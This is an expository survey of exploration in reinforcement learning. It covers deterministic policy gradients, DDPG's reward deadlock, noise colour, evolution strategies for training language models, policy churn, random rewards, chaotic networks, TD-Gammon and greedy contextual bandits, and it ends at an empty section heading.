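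Subtracting a baseline greatly reduces the number of trips the robot needs. If it uses $R - 9$ in place of $R$, it needs about 34 trips at $\sigma = 0.1$. But the formula still divides any unpredictable part of the reward by $\sigma$. If the reward also varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1, the robot needs about 130 trips at $\sigma = 0.1$ and about 10,000 at $\sigma = 0.01$. At $\sigma = 0$, every trip has the same speed, and the formula gives no estimate.

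### The deterministic policy gradient

A deterministic policy does have a gradient, though the score function cannot supply it. Silver, Lever and colleagues (2014), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms*, proved that if rewards and transitions vary smoothly with the action, then

$$\nabla_\theta J(\mu_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho^\mu}\Bigl[\nabla_\theta \mu_\theta(s)\;\nabla_a Q^\mu(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu_\theta(s)}\Bigr].$$

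The distribution $\rho^\mu$ weights each state by how often the policy visits it, with later visits discounted. $\nabla_\theta\mu_\theta(s)$ measures how the chosen action changes with the parameters. $\nabla_a Q^\mu$ measures how the value changes with the action, given that the agent follows the policy afterwards.

For example, let the robot's speed be $\theta x$, where $x$ is the clear distance ahead in metres. With $\theta = 0.5$ and $x = 2$, the speed is 1. Raising $\theta$ by 0.01 raises the speed by 0.02. If the slope of the value with respect to speed is 4, the value rises by about 0.08. This state therefore contributes $2 \times 4 = 8$ to the gradient.

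Before this theorem, researchers had believed that such a gradient did not exist or required a model of the environment. Silver and colleagues also proved that the ordinary stochastic gradient converges to the deterministic one as $\sigma$ goes to zero. However, the variance of the score-function estimate grows without limit as its average approaches the right value. The deterministic formula avoids this variance because it doesn't average over actions. It can therefore need far fewer samples when an action has many components, and Silver and colleagues found a significant advantage on such tasks, including the control of a simulated octopus arm.

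In exchange, the agent needs the slope of $Q$ around the chosen action. If the robot always drives at 1 metre per second, it learns that this speed is worth 9. A value of $9 + 4(v-1)$ fits its data perfectly, and so does $9 - 4(v-1)$, although one tells the robot to speed up and the other to slow down. The problem is explicit in the form of value estimate that Silver and colleagues recommend for their method:

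$$Q_w(s,a) = \bigl(a-\mu_\theta(s)\bigr)^{\!\top}\,\nabla_\theta\mu_\theta(s)^{\!\top}\,w + V(s).$$

The weights $w$ determine the slope. If every recorded action equals $\mu_\theta(s)$, the first term is always zero, and every value of $w$ fits the data equally well. A neural network would still produce some slope, but that slope would come from its starting weights and its extrapolation from other states.

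Silver and his co-authors concluded that behaving deterministically does not, in general, ensure adequate exploration and may lead to poor solutions. They made one exception, for environments noisy enough to provide the variation themselves. Their main algorithm separates the two roles, with a noisy behaviour policy and a deterministic target policy. It has two learning components, an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates $Q$:

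1. The agent takes an action from the behaviour policy, for example $a = \mu_\theta(s)$ plus noise, and observes the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$.
2. It moves the critic's estimate $Q(s,a)$ towards $r + \gamma\,Q(s',\mu_\theta(s'))$.
3. It changes the actor's parameters in the direction $\nabla_\theta\mu_\theta(s)\,\nabla_a Q(s,a)$, with the slope taken at $a = \mu_\theta(s)$.

The noise enters only in the first step, where it gives the critic data on both sides of the chosen action. In principle, deliberate variation could provide such data too. If the robot alternated between 0.9 and 1.1 metres per second, it would observe rewards of 8.56 and 9.36 and could calculate the slope of 4 from two trips. With many action components, it would have to vary each one, and a fixed pattern could coincide with some pattern in the environment.

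Removing the noise altogether is harder. Montenegro and colleagues note that Xiong and others proved in 2022 that a fully deterministic version of the method converges to a point of zero gradient. The proof assumes that the policy explores sufficiently by itself, which is standard for stochastic policies but very demanding for deterministic ones. Montenegro and colleagues conclude that fully deterministic learning of this kind is possible only when the environment is highly regular.

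### A deadlock that random actions do not break

Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) applies these steps with neural networks and a memory of past experience. In *The Problem with DDPG*, Matheron, Perrin and Sigaud (2019) found that DDPG can fail on an almost trivial task. An agent starts at position 0 on a line and moves at most 0.1 left or right at each step. Moving below zero earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, so any step left from the start is enough. Otherwise there is no reward, and the episode ends after 50 steps.

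DDPG succeeded in only 94% of runs with Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise, the drifting noise used in the original algorithm. This noise starts at zero in each episode and is small at first, so poor exploration could have caused the failures. The researchers replaced it with what they call probabilistic noise, where the agent takes a uniformly random action with probability 0.1 at each step and otherwise follows its policy exactly. Every episode then has at least a 5% chance of success on the first step. About 1% of the 10,000 runs still failed after 100,000 steps.

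The failed runs had rewarded experience to learn from. After each episode, the algorithm trained on thousands of remembered steps, about six of which, on average, included a reward. Yet the policy moved right at full speed from every position.

Matheron and colleagues traced the failure to the updates. Before the agent has found any reward, training on random starting networks can already push the actor to one extreme, and in about half the runs it drifts to the right. When the agent then moves left by chance, the critic learns that this one step is worth 1. It does not learn that a position further right is worth anything, because its update assumes that the agent will continue with its own policy and keep going right. The critic therefore settles on

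$$Q(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s+a<0,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This function is a step, and it is flat at the action the policy chooses, 0.1 to the right. Its slope there is zero, so the actor does not change. As long as the actor does not change, the critic is already correct for every remembered step, so it does not change either. The researchers proved that neither update can leave this state, whatever experience the memory contains.

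They confirmed this by replacing the behaviour policy after 20,000 steps with the optimal one, which always moves left. Even with this ideal data, the stuck runs stayed stuck. The timing of the first reward mattered far more than the amount of reward. Every run that found a reward within 50 steps eventually succeeded, compared with only 87% of runs that found none in the first 1,600 steps.

Random actions are therefore not enough for this kind of learner, even when they provide all the coverage it needs. Q-learning would not get stuck here, because its update takes the maximum value over actions. DDPG cannot easily compute that maximum when actions are continuous, so it uses the actor's choice instead, and a poor actor then also distorts the critic's value estimates.

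Matheron et al. proved that the same flatness arises in any deterministic environment where rewards come only at the end of an episode. The value of an action then depends only on the size of the reward and the number of steps to reach it, and a small change in the action usually alters neither. TD3, the successor to DDPG, uses the same two updates and has the same weakness. In practice the deadlock is rarer than this suggests, because neural networks cannot represent a perfect step and usually smooth it into a slope that leads the actor towards the reward. A run fails when the approximation instead leaves a dip between the current action and the better one.

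A small change to the actor's update quickly raised the success rate to 100%. The modified algorithm draws 100 possible actions, evaluates each with the critic and moves the actor towards the best one, even if it is far from the current choice. The agent compares these actions only in its calculations, without carrying them out, and on this task evenly spaced candidates would work as well as random ones.

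The researchers also tested HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that earned a reward only when its speed exceeded a threshold. The modified algorithm did better than DDPG. They then let a good pre-trained policy control one episode in 20, so that the memory always contained what the agent needed to learn. DDPG improved greatly but still did not fully solve the task. Other weaknesses of DDPG may contribute to its failures on a task this complex, so the result does not show how often the deadlock occurs.

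### Learning with noise and deploying without it

Many practitioners avoid the deterministic gradient by training a noisy policy with the score function and then switching off the noise. Montenegro and colleagues analysed the consequences for action noise and for parameter-space exploration. The latter is related to evolution strategies and, in their analysis, draws new parameters once per episode.

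A policy trained with noise can perform worse than the best deterministic policy once the noise is switched off, because the best policy under noise may differ from the best one without it. Suppose the parcel robot's reward rises by 1 for each extra metre per second up to a speed of 1.5, then falls by 9 for each extra metre per second because the parcel starts to slide. Without noise, the robot should drive at exactly 1.5. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the best setting is 1.37, so that the speed exceeds 1.5 only 10% of the time. If the noise is then switched off, the robot drives at 1.37 and earns 0.13 less than the best deterministic policy. Doubling $\sigma$ would double this loss.

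For tasks where small changes in the actions or parameters have limited effects, Montenegro and colleagues proved that the loss is at most proportional to the noise. If $J_D$ is the performance without noise, $J_D^*$ its maximum and $\theta_\sigma^*$ the best parameters for a policy with noise $\sigma$, then

$$J_D^* - J_D(\theta_\sigma^*) \;\leq\; 2L\sqrt{d}\,\sigma.$$

The constant $L$ measures how sharply performance can change when the actions or parameters change. The dimension $d$ is the number of action components for action noise and the number of parameters for parameter noise. On some problems the loss is at least $0.28\,L\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$, so the bound cannot be improved by more than a constant factor.

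Reducing the noise improves the deployed policy but slows learning, because the variance of the gradient estimate grows. The table gives the order of the amount of data that guarantees coming within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, omitting factors that depend on the task's length.

| Environment and policy | Noise fixed at $\sigma$ | Noise reduced in proportion to $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth | $d/(\sigma^2\varepsilon^3)$ | $d^2/\varepsilon^5$ |
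| Less smooth | $d^2/(\sigma^4\varepsilon^3)$ | $d^4/\varepsilon^7$ |

With fixed noise, halving $\varepsilon$ takes 8 times as much data, but the loss from switching off the noise remains. Reducing the noise at the same time removes that loss, but halving $\varepsilon$ then takes 32 or 128 times as much data. These are upper limits, assuming the problem has no local optimum much worse than the best policy. They are not meant as a recipe for choosing $\sigma$.

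Action noise is the better choice when a policy has thousands of parameters but controls only a few motors, because $d$ is then small. Parameter noise is better for long tasks, because the bound for action noise has an additional factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$.

Experiments on three simulated robots followed this pattern. Action noise produced the best deployed policies for the hopping and running robots, whose policies had more parameters, while parameter noise worked best for the swimming robot, whose policy had fewer parameters and whose episodes were longer. Montenegro and colleagues tried noise variances from 0.01 to 100, with only five runs per setting, and the best deployed policies came from variances of 1 or 10. More noise widened the gap between a policy's performance with noise and without it.

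### How much noise, and in what shape

The type of noise matters as well as the amount. *Action Noise in Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hollenstein, Auddy and colleagues, 2022) compares independent Gaussian noise with Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise, which drifts over time, on a version of the mountain-car task. Each push reduces the reward and reaching the top adds 100, so an agent that has never reached the top does best by standing still. When noise alone drove the car, both types produced almost the same average return, about −30. But three standard algorithms, each trained with both types, learned the task only with Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise.

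Independent random pushes largely cancel. A hundred of them, each of typical size 0.1, move a freely drifting agent about 1 unit from its start, while a hundred pushes of 0.1 in the same direction move it 10 units. Engineers classify noise by colour, according to how correlated successive pushes are. The noise's power at frequency $f$ is proportional to $f^{-\beta}$. White noise ($\beta = 0$) is independent from step to step, red noise ($\beta = 2$) changes direction slowly, and pink noise ($\beta = 1$) is in between.

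Across six tasks, Hollenstein and colleagues found that larger noise generally led the agent to visit more states, but on most of the tasks, visiting more states was associated with worse performance. For example, a hopping robot that keeps falling over can visit many unusual states while learning little about hopping. The best type and size of noise depended on the task. Shrinking the noise during training generally improved the learned policy and made results vary less between runs, although the original descriptions of DDPG and TD3 don't include this step.

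A smaller study of a simulated quadcopter also shows that too much noise can hurt performance. In *Dynamic Entropy Tuning in Reinforcement Learning Low-Level Quadcopter Control*, Mahran, Gamal and El-Badawy (2024) trained TD3 to hover with two levels of added noise. Performance peaked and then declined at both levels, with a larger decline at the higher one. SAC, which learns how random its policy should be, did best without external noise, and adding some caused a similar decline. The study trained only one agent per setting, so chance may explain part of the difference.

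In 2023 Eberhard and colleagues recommended pink noise as a default, but later comparisons complicate that advice. *Infant Spontaneous Movement Noise Improves Exploration in Deep RL* compared noise colours on 12 tasks with TD3 and SAC. On average, moderately correlated noise did best and red and Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise did worst, but the differences were small. The best option raised $\beta$ from 0.7 to 0.9 during training, to imitate the changing movements of infants, and it beat white noise in only 56% of paired runs. With TD3 alone, noise with a fixed, moderate colour did not beat white noise.

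Red noise did much better in a test on robot manipulation. In *Fade to...Red?*, López and Cruz (2026) trained SAC in 6,000 simulated runs on four tasks, three with a robot arm and one with a robot hand, and switched off the noise for evaluation. Averaged over the tasks, SAC learned faster with red noise than with white, and as fast as with pink. Most of the gain came from the simplest task, moving the gripper to a target, where the average success rate during training rose from 55% to 66%. On a task that required grasping a block, SAC learned significantly more slowly with 15 of the 48 coloured options than with white noise, perhaps because correlated noise can hold the gripper open or shut for too long. No colour led to a significantly higher success rate at the end of training.

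Red noise probably gave different results because the tasks differed in length. Episodes in the manipulation study lasted only 50 to 100 steps, so the arm had to cover distance quickly. When driven by noise alone, the gripper's maximum distance from its start averaged 61 centimetres with red noise and 25 with white. In longer tasks, noise this strongly correlated can push an agent against the edge of its space and keep it there.

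The clearest benefit of red noise was smoother movement. López and Cruz measured jerk, the abruptness of changes in the commanded motion, which can wear out motors and cause dangerous vibration. Jerk with red noise was about a third of that with white noise. The colour of the noise late in training affected jerk but not learning, so a designer can make the later movements smoother without slowing the agent's progress. López and Cruz have not yet confirmed the benefit on a physical robot.

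## Can variation inside the learner replace random actions?

Slowly drifting noise pushes an agent in one direction for many steps, and parameter-space exploration can do so for a whole episode. An agent's behaviour can also vary because learning keeps changing its estimates. In several experiments, agents whose behaviour varied in these ways learned well without choosing individual actions at random. Nearly all of these agents still used random numbers somewhere, and when one experiment removed the main sources of variation, learning often collapsed.

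### Testing one changed policy at a time

Evolution strategies, a family of search methods from the 1970s, learn entirely from changes to the parameters. A simple version starts with parameters $\theta$ and repeats four steps:

1. Draw $N$ lists of Gaussian random numbers, $\epsilon_1, \ldots, \epsilon_N$, each with one number per parameter.
2. For each list, let a policy with parameters $\theta + \sigma\epsilon_n$ attempt the task, always taking its highest-ranked action, and record its reward $R_n$.
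3. Subtract the average reward from each $R_n$ and divide by the standard deviation, which gives a score $Z_n$.
4. Move the parameters towards the lists that scored well:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} Z_n\,\epsilon_n.$$

Suppose the parcel robot's policy has one parameter, its speed, now set to 1 metre per second, and its reward is again $10 - 4(v-1.5)^2$. Four changed copies drive at 0.9, 0.95, 1.05 and 1.1 metres per second and earn 8.56, 8.79, 9.19 and 9.36. The faster copies score above average, so with $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.05$ the update raises the speed to about 1.04. The robot has learned which way to change its speed, although each copy drove at a constant speed.

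Evolution strategies make a random draw before each trip instead of during it, so someone who watched the robot over many trips would still see its speed vary at random.

The same comparison applies to discrete actions. Softmax selection is equivalent to adding fresh, suitably distributed random numbers to the action scores at every step and choosing the action with the highest total. If the parameters are changed once and then held fixed, the agent makes the same choice whenever it meets the same situation. This difference matters most in long tasks. If random choice has a 0.1% chance of ruining the task at each step, about 63% of 1,000-step episodes will fail. A policy with changed parameters may also be bad, but a good one can finish the task.

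The disadvantage is that the agent gets one score for the whole attempt and no indication of which actions contributed to it. The bounds of Montenegro and colleagues suggest that the amount of data needed can also grow with the number of parameters. For these reasons, researchers long assumed that evolution strategies could not train models with billions of parameters.

### Language models trained without sampled words

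A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. During reinforcement learning, the model normally draws each token from its predicted probabilities. Under greedy decoding, it takes the most probable token every time.

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used evolution strategies to train language models with up to 14 billion parameters, changing all the parameters at once. They tested only 30 changed copies of the model per update, whereas earlier work on far smaller networks had used 10,000 or more. Each copy decoded greedily, so any difference in reward between copies came from their parameters.

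Their main test was Countdown, in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, given 100, 50, 6 and 3, it can make 950 as $100 \times (6+3) + 50$. The models trained on 200 problems and were tested on 2,000 others. All methods could evaluate the same number of answers during training. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. For reinforcement learning, it shows the best of five set-ups for each model.

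| Model | Before training | Best reinforcement learning | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.1 | 13.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.7 | 31.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 10.0 | 43.8 | 60.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 31.2 | 57.5 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4 | 14.9 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 | 47.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

Evolution strategies beat reinforcement learning on every model, but the margin depended a lot on the reinforcement-learning implementation and method. For Qwen-2.5-3B, one implementation of GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method, reached 32.5% at its best setting. Another implementation reached 37.8%, and a modified method called Dr. GRPO reached 43.8%. The lead of evolution strategies was 28 points over the first implementation and about 17 over Dr. GRPO. For the smallest Qwen model, changing the implementation and method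 raised the reinforcement-learning result from 0.5% to 13.5%. On standard mathematics tests, Qiu and colleagues found evolution strategies competitive with strong reinforcement-learning models but not clearly better.

Replications have given mixed results. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared GRPO with evolution strategies on two small models and four tasks, and GRPO did better in seven of the eight cases. On Countdown, GRPO scored 56.4% and evolution strategies 53.0% with Qwen-2.5-1.5B, while with Llama-3.2-1B the scores were 37.6% and 15.2%. The evolution strategies score with Llama was close to the 16.8% that Qiu and colleagues reported, but the GRPO score was more than twice what they had reported. Much of the original advantage of evolution strategies on this model may therefore have come from a weak GRPO baseline.

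Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, got a result closer to the original. They trained a newer 4-billion-parameter model that initially solved 20.5% of Countdown problems. Evolution strategies raised this to 75.1% after 100 updates and 78.6% after 300, while GRPO reached 74.5%. Evolution strategies also did best with 300 updates on the other three tasks. With 100 updates, they scored 68.1% on chemistry questions, below GRPO's 74.9%.

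Together, these studies leave it unclear which method is better, but each shows that a language model can improve a great deal from trial and error without sampling any tokens at random during training.

### Most of the random change does nothing useful

Hoy and colleagues also measured how far each method moved the model's parameters. They explain most of the movement under evolution strategies as a random walk. The average of 30 random lists still contains a lot of noise, and few directions in the parameter space affect the task, so nothing corrects the rest. With $d$ parameters and $T$ updates, the squared distance from the start should be about

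$$\|\Delta\theta\|^2 \approx \frac{\alpha^2 d\,T}{N}.$$

For $\alpha = 0.00075$, 4 billion parameters, 100 updates and 30 copies, the formula gives a distance of about 87, and the measured distance was 87.3. GRPO moved the parameters by only 1.0 on the same task and reached almost the same accuracy.

The extra movement can damage other abilities. After the model trained on four tasks in turn, its score on a general-knowledge test fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies but rose slightly with GRPO. On a test of following instructions, however, evolution strategies raised the score by 2.2 points and GRPO lowered it by 1.3. Abdi and colleagues also found that evolution strategies kept eroding an older skill after performance on the new task had levelled off. The older skill ended about 10% below its best level, while GRPO left it stable.

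A learner can generate this variation with far fewer random numbers. Each changed copy of a 4,096 by 4,096 table of weights normally requires almost 17 million of them. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) introduced EGGROLL, a method that can build the change by multiplying two short lists, which requires only 8,192 random numbers for a table of this size. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculated that at this size the shortcut adds only about 0.1% to the sampling variance, assuming the reward changes roughly linearly near the current parameters. They also improved the method and tested it on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

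### What a lasting change makes possible

If a random change to the agent lasts, the agent can test it on many problems and keep it when it works. Gan and Isola (2026) relied on this idea alone in *Neural Thickets*. They made up to 5,000 randomly changed copies of a language model, scored each on a small set of problems, kept the best 50, and answered each new problem by a vote among those copies. The method made no repeated updates, yet it was competitive with PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies for the same training computation. However, the final system takes 50 times as much computation to run as a single copy, and part of the gain came from better-formatted answers instead of better reasoning.

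Gan and Isola concluded that many specialised versions of a large trained model lie close to it in parameter space. They found that a larger fraction of random parameter changes helped in larger models, which would explain why so few trials can be enough.

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, showed that similar gains are possible without changing the parameters. They drew one random number for each token in the vocabulary and added these same numbers to the model's token scores throughout every answer. At each step, the model chose the token with the highest resulting score. If one token usually scored slightly higher than another, the added numbers could consistently reverse their order. After the same selection and voting, a 7-billion-parameter model went from 63.3% to 81.3% on a set of math problems. Changing the parameters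 gave 74.7% with the same number of trials, and 80.7% with five times as many.

With randomly sampled tokens and a vote over 50 answers, the unchanged model scored 77.7% on the same problems. On Countdown it scored 92.1%, compared with 91.7% for changed parameters and 90.7% for fixed biases. For a strong model, then, most of the benefit came from voting over varied answers, and fresh noise at every step worked almost as well. Weaker models benefited more from selection because it removed unreliable versions before the vote. Selection needs a perturbation that the agent can reuse, which ordinary sampling does not provide.

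A lasting change also lets a designer reward behaviour that spans several conversations. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked each changed model a factual question and, in a separate conversation, whether it knew the answer, then based the reward on both replies. Training made the models much better at telling whether they knew an answer. On a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means moderate ability, Qwen-2.5-3B rose from 0.29 to 1.02.

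Some recent methods combine lasting changes with random actions. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Explore with Parameter-Space Noise*, added noise to a model's parameters before it wrote each set of practice answers, while still sampling the tokens. They report that the trained models were more likely to solve a mathematics problem at least once in many attempts. *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026) describes a method that learns how much parameter noise to use, and reports that it can speed up training without extra practice answers. These results suggest that adding lasting changes to random sampling helps, but neither study tested whether the sampling was still necessary.

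### Greedy agents that keep changing their minds

Learning itself can change a policy so often that the agent explores without any deliberate noise. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022), Schaul, Barreto and colleagues studied this in agents that play Atari video games. The agents are descendants of DQN, an algorithm that combines Q-learning with a neural network that estimates action values. After a single update, the action with the highest estimate changed in roughly 10% of states. When the researchers asked more than 50 specialists how many updates such a change would take, the median guess was 1,000.

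Over about 10 million updates, the preferred action in an average state changes about a million times. Most of these changes are not improvements. In Pong, the preferred action still changed in about 5% of states per update after the agent was playing about as well as possible.

Such an agent can escape the trap of the two-armed bandit because its neural network uses the same weights for every state and action. An update based on one action therefore also shifts the estimates for the others, and when two estimates are close, a small shift can reverse their order.

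To test whether this churn helps exploration, Schaul and colleagues trained a DoubleDQN agent in four ways, with or without its usual 1% of random actions, and acting with either its live network or a delayed copy. The live network changed every 16 frames of the game. The delayed copy changed only every 120,000 frames, so the greedy policy stayed fixed for about 7,500 updates at a time.

| Network that chose the actions | 1% random actions | No random actions |
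|---|---|---|
| Live | The standard agent | Performed well in many games |
| Delayed | Sometimes did worse than the standard agent | Performance often collapsed |

The delay also made the agent slower to use what it had learned, but 120,000 frames is a tiny part of the training, so this is unlikely to explain the collapse. Churn and random actions could therefore replace each other in many games, although their relative importance varied from game to game. Each version was run only three times per game, so the overall pattern is more trustworthy than any single result.

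The experiment did not remove chance completely. All four versions took random actions at first, at a rate that fell over the first 2% of training. This early period may have supplied experience that the agents could not have found by greedy play. The network also learned from randomly chosen batches of remembered steps. Schaul and colleagues think churn arises when noisy updates like these affect a network whose estimates are all connected. When they replaced most of the network with a simple linear model, churn fell sharply.

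Churn also explores selectively. It mostly switches between actions with similar estimates, which helps in games where a clearly bad action ends the episode. It would do little for the parcel robot whose estimates are 6 for the corridor and 1.8 for the lift, because small shifts would not reverse that order. The robot may still need random actions, or a rule for trying neglected ones.

Exploration seems to require much less churn than these agents produce. Most of the benefit remained when the acting network changed only about once every 1,000 updates. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect of Value and Policy Churn* (Tang and Berseth, 2024) later supported this by showing that several standard algorithms learned better when updates were discouraged from changing a network's outputs for unrelated states. Those algorithms also had their usual means of exploring,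 so they could manage with less churn.

### Random rewards

A designer can also cause such changes on purpose by adding noise to the rewards the agent learns from. Suppose the greedy agent is stuck on arm A, with estimates of 0.5 for A and 0 for B, and moves its estimate for A one tenth of the way towards each new reward. If the designer adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each reward, the estimate varies around A's true value with a standard deviation of about 0.23. It usually falls below 0 within a few hundred rounds, and the agent then tries B.

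If the step size shrank so that the agent averaged all the rewards it had received from A, the noise would gradually cancel out, and the agent might never try B again.

*Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation* (Ma, Fu and colleagues, 2025) developed this into a general method that adds noise to rewards and reduces it to a low level during training. The method is most useful when rewards are rare, because an agent that has received only zeros has no reason to prefer one action over another, and random rewards keep changing which action looks best. Unlike a bonus for novelty, the method doesn't require a record of what the agent has already tried.

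Ma and colleagues proved that, after one step of training, noise in the learning targets makes a network's outputs vary more across inputs without changing their expected average. They argue that this also makes the agent's paths through the environment more varied. But Hollenstein and colleagues found that more varied behaviour does not always help an agent learn.

In experiments with simulated walking robots, robot arms and robot hands, PPO and SAC did better with reward noise than without it. Both algorithms still chose their actions at random, so the experiments show that reward noise can improve exploration, but not that it can replace random actions.

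### Variation without random draws

In all these methods, the variation depends at least partly on random numbers. A chaotic process can produce irregular behaviour from a fixed rule. A simple example is

$$x_{t+1} = 4x_t(1-x_t).$$

Starting from 0.3, the rule gives 0.84, 0.54, 0.99, 0.02, 0.09, 0.32, 0.87 and 0.45. If the parcel robot takes the lift whenever the number is above one half, it takes the lift three times, the corridor three times, the lift once and then the corridor once. For almost every starting value, the choices have the same long-run statistics as tosses of a fair coin. But the rule makes no random draws, so two robots with the same starting value would make the same choices. If their starting values differed by a millionth, they would start making different choices after about 20 steps.

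Used this way, the formula is little more than a pseudo-random number generator. Shibata and Sakashita (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning with Internal-Dynamics-Based Exploration Using a Chaotic Neural Network*, instead put the chaos inside the network that chooses the actions. The network's neurons feed back into one another strongly enough to keep its activity irregular, which varies the agent's behaviour without added noise. Because learning changes the network, it can also change how much the agent explores.

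*Chaos-Based Reinforcement Learning with TD3* (Matsuki, Sakemi and Aihara, 2024) combined the idea with TD3, a modern algorithm. On a simple task of moving to a goal, the agents explored less as they learned and began to explore again when the environment changed. The strength of the chaos had to fall within a suitable range. This method comes closer to learning without chance than evolution strategies or policy churn do, although designers usually still set a network's starting connections at random. The evidence comes from a small task, and chaos gives no more information than random numbers do about which actions are worth trying.

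## When does the world supply enough variation for a greedy agent?

Variation can also come from outside the learner. A greedy agent gets stuck when it underrates an action and then gets no new data about it. If the environment keeps supplying such data, the agent can learn well without exploring, as in backgammon and some problems of personalised treatment and stock control.

### Dice that vary the game

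The best-known case is TD-Gammon, a neural network that learned backgammon by playing against itself (Tesauro, 1995, *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*). The network scored every legal move for the current dice roll. From the first game, when its weights were random, it always played the highest-scoring move for both sides. After each move, the learning rule shifted the previous scores towards the new one, and at the end of the game towards the actual result.

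The first games lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 to 60 in normal play, but the network learned basic tactics within a few thousand games. After 200,000 games, a version given only the raw board played about as well as Neurogammon, which Tesauro had trained on expert games. Later versions, which added some hand-designed features, came close to the best human players. Version 2.1 lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point.

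Two dice can give 21 different rolls, so four turns can produce up to 194,481 sequences of rolls. The dice also help to correct underestimates. The network rates a move by the position it leads to, so it avoids the kinds of position it undervalues when it can. But sometimes a roll leaves no better option, and the network then learns what the position is worth as the game continues.

Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, tested how much of TD-Gammon's success depended on Tesauro's learning rule. They kept self-play and the greedy choice of moves but replaced the learning rule with simple hill-climbing. Their program added small random changes to a copy of the current champion and played the two against each other. If the copy won enough games, the program moved the champion's weights 5% of the way towards the copy's. After 100,000 generations,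 the champion won 40% of its games against a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences. Pollack and Blair concluded that much of TD-Gammon's success came from self-play and the nature of backgammon. Their method explored by changing parameters at random, so TD-Gammon is the better example of learning without deliberate exploration.

Chess and Go have no dice, so a deterministic program that plays itself would repeat the same game, except where learning had changed its preferred moves. Pollack and Blair note that self-play in such games tends to cover only a narrow range of positions, so designers usually add variation. *Temporal Difference Learning of Position Evaluation in the Game of Go*, by Schraudolph and colleagues (1994), describes a program that drew its moves at random and gradually came to favour those it rated highest. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind trained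 entirely by self-play in 2017, added noise to its search and sampled its opening moves. A designer could also vary the games by prescribing different openings, as in earlier work by Fogel that Pollack and Blair mention, so these examples don't prove that Go requires random moves.

Dice alone are not enough either. Pollack and Blair point out that in Monopoly, which also uses dice, an early lead in property tends to grow. But in backgammon, one roll can reverse which player is likely to win, even late in the game. They believe this continuing uncertainty was critical to the program's success.

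### Patients who differ

In a contextual bandit, the agent sees information about each case, called the context, before it chooses an arm. For example, a doctor sees a patient's records before choosing a treatment. In the linear version, the context is a list of numbers $X$, arm $i$ gives an average reward of $X^\top\beta_i$, and the agent has to learn the weights $\beta_i$.

Suppose each patient has a single score $x$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ equally often. Treatment A has an average benefit of $0.5x$ and treatment B has an average benefit of $x$, so B is better for $+1$ patients and A is better for $-1$ patients. The agent knows A's weight but, after an unlucky trial, estimates B's weight as $-0.2$ instead of 1. It therefore wrongly gives A to every $+1$ patient. It gives B to the $-1$ patients because it expects a benefit of $0.2$ from B and $-0.5$ from A. Their average benefit is actually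 $-1$, which soon shows that B's weight is close to 1, and the agent starts giving B to the $+1$ patients. Underestimating B for the $+1$ patients meant overestimating it for the $-1$ patients, and a greedy agent corrects overestimates like this one by acting on them.

Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, state the general requirement, which they call covariate diversity. For some $\lambda_0 > 0$ and every vector $u$,

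$$\lambda_{\min}\Bigl(\mathbb{E}\bigl[XX^\top\,\mathbb{1}\{X^\top u \geq 0\}\bigr]\Bigr) \;\geq\; \lambda_0.$$

Here $u$ is any possible difference between the estimated weights of two arms. The indicator $\mathbb{1}\{X^\top u \geq 0\}$ is 1 for patients for whom the first arm looks at least as good as the second, and 0 for the rest. The smallest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\min}$, measures how much the contexts of the selected patients vary in the direction where they vary least. So each arm looks best for a group of patients varied enough to estimate all its weights, however wrong the current estimates are. In the example, $\lambda_0$ is one half.

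Bastani and colleagues proved that with two arms and covariate diversity, the greedy agent's regret grows only logarithmically, the best rate any algorithm can achieve. The theorem also assumes that contexts and weights are bounded and that few patients are close to the point where both arms are equally good.

Covariate diversity is a strong condition. It fails if the rewards include a constant term, which lets one treatment be better than another by the same amount for everyone. An agent that badly underestimates B's constant may consider B worse for every patient and never use it again. The ordinary two-armed bandit has only a constant term, so a greedy agent has no protection from this mistake. The theorem also doesn't cover three or more arms, because an arm could then look second best for every patient, and the agent would never choose it. For these cases, Bastani and colleagues proved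 only a lower bound on the probability that greedy choice succeeds. The bound is higher with less noise, fewer arms or more starting data.

### A test for when to start exploring

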